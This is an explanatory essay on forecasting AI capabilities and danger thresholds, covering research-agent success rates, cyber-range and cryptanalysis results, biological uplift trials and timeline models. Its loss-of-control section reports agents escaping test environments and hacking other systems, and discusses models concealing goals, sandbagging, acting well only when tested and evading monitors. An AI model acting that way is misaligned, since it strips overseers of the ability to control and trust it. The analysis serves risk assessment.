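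In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the success rates only because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction.

The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

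| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Surprisingly, programming ranks lowest, even though its benchmark scores have risen fastest. Task length may explain part of this, because checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing the software that serves a model to users. Programming inside a large company also depends on existing systems and undocumented habits, which METR's tasks mostly lack.

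Agents can be useful at these success rates. If a researcher delegates a three-hour task to an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, checks the result, and does the work themselves when the agent fails, delegating saves time on average as long as the check takes less than 83 minutes. Checking is not always quick, though. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. When OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months, but the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models still came mostly from people.

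Google has published less. In its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that humans remain involved even where agents have automated some of the work. The report also includes a chart of success by task length, similar to OpenAI's but covering a single period.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used these records to estimate 80% horizons for real research work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. The corresponding estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

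Those six- and nine-hour figures are estimates, not METR measurements. They rely on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from an error in the rule. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is about four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's internal figure, although Mythos Preview is another company's model.

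METR and OpenAI may also be basing their times on people with different levels of experience. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, that alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges the difference but puts it at up to tenfold, too little to explain the whole gap. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how experienced that person is meant to be.

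### Is the gap constant or growing?

If horizons on real work are shorter than on benchmarks by a constant factor, forecasts only need to be pushed back by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 1.8 years at one doubling every 131 days. If horizons on real work are also growing more slowly, the delay gets longer for forecasts further ahead. The table shows when agents would reach 80% success on 167-hour tasks (one working month), starting from October 2026.

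| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling time | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (benchmark-based) | 131 days | April 2028 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real tasks) | 131 days | February 2030 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's real tasks) | 262 days | June 2033 |

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's percentages for March and October allow a rough check. The calculation below assumes that tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and that the success rate falls as tasks get longer, following a logistic curve like METR's.

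| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, growth on real work was only slightly slower than the growth METR found, a doubling every 4.3 months. At 80% it was far slower, which agrees with Naam. But the 80% figure in the bottom row relies on extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the calculation, and the published percentages are rounded too coarsely for that. Rounding alone means the change at 80% could be anything from a 25% fall to more than a doubling. At 50%, rounding affects the result less, and the doubling time stays between about four and six months.

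Changes in what people delegate to agents could also hide progress. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and three-quarters of requests are easy. The overall success rate is 50%. The agents then improve to 80% and 40%, and users respond by making three-quarters of their requests hard. The overall rate is still 50%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the agents improved. Success rates could also overstate progress, if people learn which jobs agents are good at and stop giving them the rest.

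A large gap between performance on tests and in real work is therefore well supported, though nobody knows how much of it comes from differences in how task time is measured. The evidence that real-work performance is growing more slowly covers only a few months, comes mostly from one company, and depends on the success rate required. A forecaster who needs an agent to be right 80% of the time should take the possibility of slower growth seriously. For a threshold set at 50% success, OpenAI's data give little reason to use a much longer doubling time than METR's.

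### Why a long proof can go better than a short errand

Agents have solved some mathematical problems that are far longer than anything in these records. Google (2026) describes a system in which teams of agents work for hours or days, criticising and revising each other's work. The system solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science using the Gemini 3.7 Flash model. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, for which the proof-checking language Lean verified proofs of more than 40 pages.

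Checking an agent's work can let it complete long tasks even if it sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 40 steps without an error. If a program checks every step and the agent can try each one up to three times, the chance rises to 99.5%, provided that its errors are independent. The agent is just as likely to make a mistake on each try, but it can correct the mistake before moving on. Checking only the final result also helps a lot, since 22 complete attempts at 13% each give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

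Repeated attempts don't help if the agent can never do one of the steps. We also can't tell from seven solved problems how often such teams fail. Mathematicians can accept a high failure rate when a failed proof wastes only computing time. But a parent can't repeat the school pick-up 22 times and keep the best attempt, and no program will catch a mistake before a child is left waiting. Hacking is closer to mathematics in allowing repeated attempts and automatic checks, so an agent too unreliable for office work may still be dangerous.

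## When does a capability become dangerous?

How reliable an agent must be to carry out an attack depends on the number of steps in the attack and the consequences of a failed attempt. Either factor can make danger rise abruptly even when capability improves steadily.

### How small gains add up over many steps

Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, completes the attack in 12% of attempts (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it completes the attack in 82% of attempts. In the table, the agent's error rate per step halves every year.

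| Year | Error rate per step | Completes 20 steps | Completes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | practically never |
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 88% | 53% |

The agent improves at a constant proportional rate, yet its success rate on the 20-step attack rises from 1% to 60% in three years. It reaches a 50% success rate on the 100-step attack about 2.3 years later than on the 20-step one.

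The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw something similar in April 2026. It ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. The attack would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The average number of steps rose by 38%, but an attacker who needed the whole network would have failed with the older model.

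If all 32 steps were equally hard, those averages would imply complete takeovers in 22% and 46% of attempts. The actual rates were lower. That could be chance, given so few attempts, or a few steps may have been much harder than the rest.

Competition can also magnify small differences. The best professional footballers can win ten times as many championships and earn ten times as much as the rest, but Lewis points out that Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast. Chess engines never lose to people now, largely because they don't make clear mistakes. An attacker who finds flaws slightly faster than a company fixes them could have a similarly large advantage.

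### When another try helps

Suppose an attack succeeds only 5% of the time, but the attacker can try again. The chance that at least one of 50 independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

Retries help this much only if a failed attempt has few consequences and success is easy to recognise. With 50 candidate solutions, the attacker would probably have two or three that were right, but identifying them might take more skill than the attacker had.

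Failed attempts can also alert a defender. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try leads the defender to shut the attacker out. With unlimited tries, the attacker's overall chance is

chance of success before detection = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p is 5%, this is 34% when d is 10% and under 10% when d is 50%. Some standard defences make failure worse for the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes British advice to limit how many requests each account can make, and to plant decoys that give early warning and use up an agent's attempts.

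Scarce materials also limit the number of tries. If the supplies last for three tries, a 5% chance of success on each gives only a 14% chance overall.

The 92% figure also relies on the tries being independent, which they aren't if the agent lacks a skill the target requires. But a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try 50 different ones, and only one needs to be within the agent's ability.

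### The debate over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tests such as three-digit addition, models up to a certain size did hardly better than guessing, while larger models did much better. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on small models would give no warning.

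*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced most of these jumps in ability to the scoring. More than 92% of the apparent cases in one large collection of tests came from two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. If a model must get all five digits of an answer right to score, raising its accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% raises its score from about 3% to about 33%. When the researchers gave credit for nearly correct answers, the scores rose smoothly.

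Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that, on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, so scoring does not fully explain why abilities can appear suddenly.

A jump in scores that comes only from all-or-nothing scoring still matters for judging danger, because an intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps in a real attack usually hasn't reached the goal. Measuring success on individual steps could give earlier warning, while success on the whole task is still close to zero.

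### How developers define their thresholds

Developers define danger thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that commit them to extra protections once a model reaches a specified level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is at the "High" level if it could amplify existing ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is at the "Critical" level if it could open up entirely new ways of causing it, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development.

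The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control among the systemic risks. It leaves developers to define the levels at which those risks become unacceptable.

These thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge whether a test result meets them. They also differ in what triggers them. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, for example, depends on what the company expects as well as what it observes.

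### Cyberattacks

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that now limits how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Its system card called this a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

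Test results have improved quickly since then. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No model could solve AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the estimate was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

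AISI responded by building harder tests. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency, helped review its defences. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

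Two models had done so by 1 December. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

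One model failed in every run, and the next succeeded in all twelve. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the difference hardly matters when runs cost so little to repeat. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded only 5% of the time, 50 runs would cost about $8,400 and give a 92% chance of at least one success, provided that the failures went unnoticed.

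That condition is the main reason to doubt the result. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller and less cluttered than a real company's network, one important Windows protection was switched off, and its security updates dated from before September 2026. A setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

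Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test also provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. But Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. A larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could each improve the results.

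The test as a whole comes very close to OpenAI's description of a High model, though how close depends on whether a network with no security staff counts as "reasonably well-defended".

### The attack on HAWK

Models have also become useful for finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind computer security. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website comes from its stated source. Its designers built it to withstand future quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a way to significantly weaken HAWK.

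The model worked partly on its own for about 60 hours and used roughly $100,000 of computing, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. It improved an existing attack by combining known methods that researchers had not connected, which cut HAWK's effective strength by about half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Doubling the key size would repair HAWK but make it less efficient than its rivals, so its developers withdrew it.

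*Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in the cryptographic scheme HAWK that years of expert review had missed. Nobody was harmed, because no production system used HAWK. If the flaw had been found ten years after adoption, it could have put a great many users at risk. Here a dangerous capability helped defenders remove a weak scheme before anyone depended on it. The case also shows that finding such a flaw may no longer require much scarce expertise.

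The same project made attacks on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times as efficient. The improvement does not threaten full AES, so the same level of skill that ended the other scheme's prospects had no practical effect on AES.

### What attackers do with cheaper models

Actual attacks have increased for less impressive reasons. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Many of the attackers combine agent software made for authorised security tests with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. For now they are easy to detect because they generate so much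 conspicuous activity.

The American cyber agency CISA described the same pattern a week later. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents at government bodies and infrastructure operators. CISA believes the AI tools let attackers pursue more targets and routes at once but do not change their methods.

A capability can become dangerous by getting cheaper, without any gain in skill. Suppose breaking into a small company succeeds 5% of the time and brings in $2,000 when it does, for an average return of $100 per attempt. If each attempt takes $500 worth of a skilled person's time, the attack isn't worth making. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, every such company becomes worth attacking. The danger from common crime therefore depends more on the price of models that are good enough to commit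 it than on the ability of the best models.

These attacks are weak evidence about the more serious harms that developers' thresholds describe. According to the NCSC, good security practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. The Record reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and others cautioned that the early claims risked overstating the immediate threat, since similar warnings had come with earlier tools.

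In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that AI would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on unpatched systems. The November reports don't contradict either judgement. But Zero Energy shows that the technical ability to carry out a fully automated advanced attack existed before the end of 2026, at least in a simulation.

### Help with biological weapons

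A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. The Critical level includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic has similarly distinguished between helping people with an undergraduate science education and helping state weapons programmes.

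Both companies began to treat models as possibly dangerous in this way in 2025. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. According to its system card, people who used the model to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, although the groups were small. OpenAI followed in July with its ChatGPT agent.

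A developer that acts when it can't rule out danger will act earlier than one that waits for proof. When it announces that a model has crossed the danger threshold therefore depends partly on how good its tests are. A better test might show that the model is still safe, or that an earlier model was already unsafe.

AISI's first review of trends, published in December 2025, found that models were beating researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. The second International AI Safety Report followed two months later, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (AAP, 2026). It finds that AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, which lowers the barriers to making a weapon. But according to the report, how much this raises the real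 risk is still very uncertain, because there are practical obstacles to producing such weapons (Inside Privacy).

Active Site, a research group, tried to measure those obstacles in a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks over several weeks. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 without them. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

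This trial is some of the best evidence that a model's knowledge does not automatically become skill in a laboratory, but it is easy to read too much into it. A 1.4-fold gain on each of five necessary tasks would make success on all five 5.4 times as likely, raising it from 1% to about 5%. A trial of this size could miss such a change. The models tested also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

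Retries help much less in biology than in hacking. Experiments are slow and use up materials, and buying more may attract attention. A failed experiment often doesn't show which step went wrong. Help with troubleshooting might let a novice find and correct the mistake, so it could matter more than any set of instructions.

Developers nevertheless have good reason to set a low threshold for biological capabilities, because a single success could kill so many people. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a catastrophic biological attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1%. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the overall chance rises to almost 10%, even though each person is still nearly certain to fail. The biological threshold is so uncertain mainly because no test on a few dozen volunteers could detect a change that small, and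 nobody can ethically test a real attack.

### Systems that act against their operators' wishes

People could lose control of an AI system even if no one misuses it. An agent might pursue a goal in a way its operators have forbidden, hide what it is doing, or interfere with attempts to stop it. To do serious damage, it would need the ability, a tendency to behave this way, and an opportunity, so a capability threshold covers only part of the risk.

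The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets two thresholds based on how well a model understands its situation and can act stealthily. A model reaches the first when these abilities are strong enough that, without further protections, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. One proposed protection is to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. A model reaches the second when such monitoring would no longer be enough. OpenAI's framework includes related abilities, such as deliberately underperforming on tests, among its research topics but sets no definite thresholds for them.

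The evidence has changed a lot within a year. In December 2025, AISI had seen early signs of the relevant abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model it tested had behaved harmfully spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The International AI Safety Report's findings in February were similar. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it found that systems had become better at operating on their own and that the risk of losing control remained.

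Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in one incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the NCSC advised organisations to restrict what agents can reach, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down. Turner notes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice followed several recent incidents. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the agency believes agents can take unauthorised actions and that the risk grows with their autonomy.

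These incidents show that agents can cross boundaries outside a laboratory exercise, but not how often agents would resist their operators, or why. An agent that breaks into another system because it is pursuing an assigned goal too single-mindedly poses a different problem from one that conceals a goal of its own. Developers could fix the first problem with clearer limits and stronger barriers. The second would be harder to find, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

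Good monitoring makes this kind of harm difficult. If a concealed plan takes 20 steps and each independently has a 95% chance of escaping notice, the whole plan escapes notice 36% of the time. A monitor that caught only 5% of suspicious steps would therefore stop most such plans. But its misses may not be independent, because a model that has learned what the monitor looks for could avoid detection at every step.

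Running more copies of a model lowers the threshold at which it becomes dangerous, even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, one in 100,000 is harmful, and monitors catch 99% of those. One harmful action still gets through each day, and that rises to ten if the company runs ten times as many agents. The threshold also falls if oversight gets weaker, so a model that was acceptable under the old arrangements may no longer be. METR has tested the internal monitoring systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI published a report in May on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

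### Why thresholds move

The level at which a capability becomes dangerous also depends on who can use the model and what protections it has. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later-generation model, about 40 times as long. However, AISI got around the protections of every system it tested. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

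Defenders can raise the threshold by making attacks harder. Haigh advised organisations to deal with software flaws within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. A model could therefore be dangerous to a hospital with outdated computers years before it is dangerous to a bank with a good security team.

Automation may help attackers first. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains that an attacker can run an agent on a network without worrying about what it breaks. A defender who lets an agent change live systems might shut down the business it is protecting. Defenders need ways to prove which actions carry little risk before they can do this safely, and Chismon says those will take time and research.

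Access is harder to reverse than the other conditions. A company that hosts its own model can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model after an incident. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards and keep using it. The same capability can therefore cross a threshold twice, first for the few people with access to an unrestricted frontier model, and later for everyone else, once an open model has the same capability.

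## How are forecast dates produced, and how have they fared?

Danger thresholds shift with defences and access, so forecasters who want a date usually choose a fixed milestone, such as AI completing tasks of a certain length or fully automating a job. They can then make a first estimate from a starting level and a growth rate with simple arithmetic.

### From a time horizon to a date

Take a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, METR's minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, and a milestone of one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

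months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(milestone / current horizon)

The milestone is 10.4 times the current horizon, or 3.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it will reach the milestone in just under 15 months, in mid-2027. If it doubles every seven months, METR's original figure, it will take almost 24 months, until early 2028. The table shows how much later these dates fall when one other assumption changes.

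| Changed assumption | Extra doublings | Delay at 4.3 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current horizon is half as long | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Milestone is ten times as long | 3.3 | 14 months | 23 months |
| 80% success instead of 50%, with the same gap as for Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Horizons on real work are 1/33 as long as on tests | 5.0 | 22 months | 35 months |

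Switching between the two doubling times moves the date by nine months, less than any of the changes in the last three rows does. So in this case the date depends more on what the system has to do, and how reliably, than on how fast the horizon grows. The growth rate matters more for more distant milestones. For a milestone of ten working months, the two rates give mid-2028 and early 2030, a gap of a year and a half.

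The starting level is also poorly known. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to a month.

An AI system may not need to be ten times better to do tasks that are ten times longer. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can fairly easily divide a month-long software project into smaller jobs. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage others and keep a project of almost any size moving. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. To the extent that it did work, measured horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially, and reaching the longer milestone would take much less than 14 extra months.

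Even a perfect calculation would give only the date when a model completes half of the month-long software tasks in a test collection like METR's. Serious harm could come earlier. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network before anyone had measured a model with a one-month horizon. Harm could also come much later, for instance if an attack depends on laboratory work or defenders fix their systems first.

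### How the AI Futures Model works

A constant doubling time leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027, simulates this feedback. Its model goes through four stages:

1. It projects effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and converts it into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
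2. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks, which speeds up research and so raises effective compute further. This stage ends with the "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.
3. AI then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This leads to the "Superhuman AI Researcher". At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI.
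4. The feedback continues until AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The project's forecasters each give a range of plausible values for the unknown quantities. The model runs many times with values drawn from those ranges, and the results form a probability distribution over dates.

The hardest quantity to set is how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project first expressed this as a time horizon, although nobody knows which horizon would be enough. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's founders, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year, after he cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. New measurements supported the shorter doubling time, but the required horizon was largely a judgement.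 At four months per doubling, lowering the required horizon alone brought the date forward by about half a year.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a method they preferred. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

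months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Assumptions, starting in mid-August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
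| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |

The advantage of this method is that the choice of endpoint hardly affects the date, but the starting uplift does. Starting at 1.04, which is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound and comes from METR's troubled trial with software developers, delays the date by almost two years. The doubling time is also partly a matter of opinion. Anthropic's staff surveys implied two months, or 3.5 after a correction for the unusually strong Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to two other researchers who thought progress felt slower.

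### The model's dates since AI 2027

AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous programming. Eight months later, the project's revised model gave representative dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reported Kokotajlo as saying that things were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In April the project moved its dates earlier, in August it moved them slightly earlier again, and in November it moved them much earlier.

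METR's assessment of Anthropic caused most of the November change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group therefore kept only the simulated runs that matched the new figure, and compared the result with simpler extrapolations.

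| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs matching a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

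All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The February date deserves the least weight. When a model gave a very low probability to something that then happened, either its unusual parameter values were right or the model is wrong. Discarding the runs that don't match allows only for the first possibility. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions. They also matched the runs to a single number, although METR's range for the overall speed-up was wide. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later.

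The simpler methods don't depend on the model in the same way, and they still give dates of 2027 or 2028. But several use Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those figures would affect more than one row.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys give much later dates. In the best-known one, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier, according to the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). They expected the full automation of human labour only in 2116. A machine that was better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the questions through. Changes in wording alone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

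The survey was also old by the time people were citing it. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports that 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, almost a year before the first reasoning model. Few researchers regularly make predictions and check how they turned out, so publishing papers on AI does not make someone a practised forecaster.

Forecasting platforms reward people for doing that. The best of them, called superforecasters, can predict which events will happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters can 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is good evidence of skill at questions that resolve within a year, but much weaker evidence of skill at dating a milestone in 2035, because few forecasts that far ahead have resolved yet. Sarma and colleagues,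 in a text that language models largely drafted, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

AI systems matched superforecasters on one set of questions in July 2026, and in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. This is one of the clearer successes for extending trend lines, since people who use that method had long predicted it for 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

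### Positions in November 2026

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This was part of a wave of revisions that Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, connects with AI speeding up research. HeadTopics reports in *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less than an even chance. He thought the updates were generally in the right direction but worried that some people were starting to treat a possibility as the baseline.

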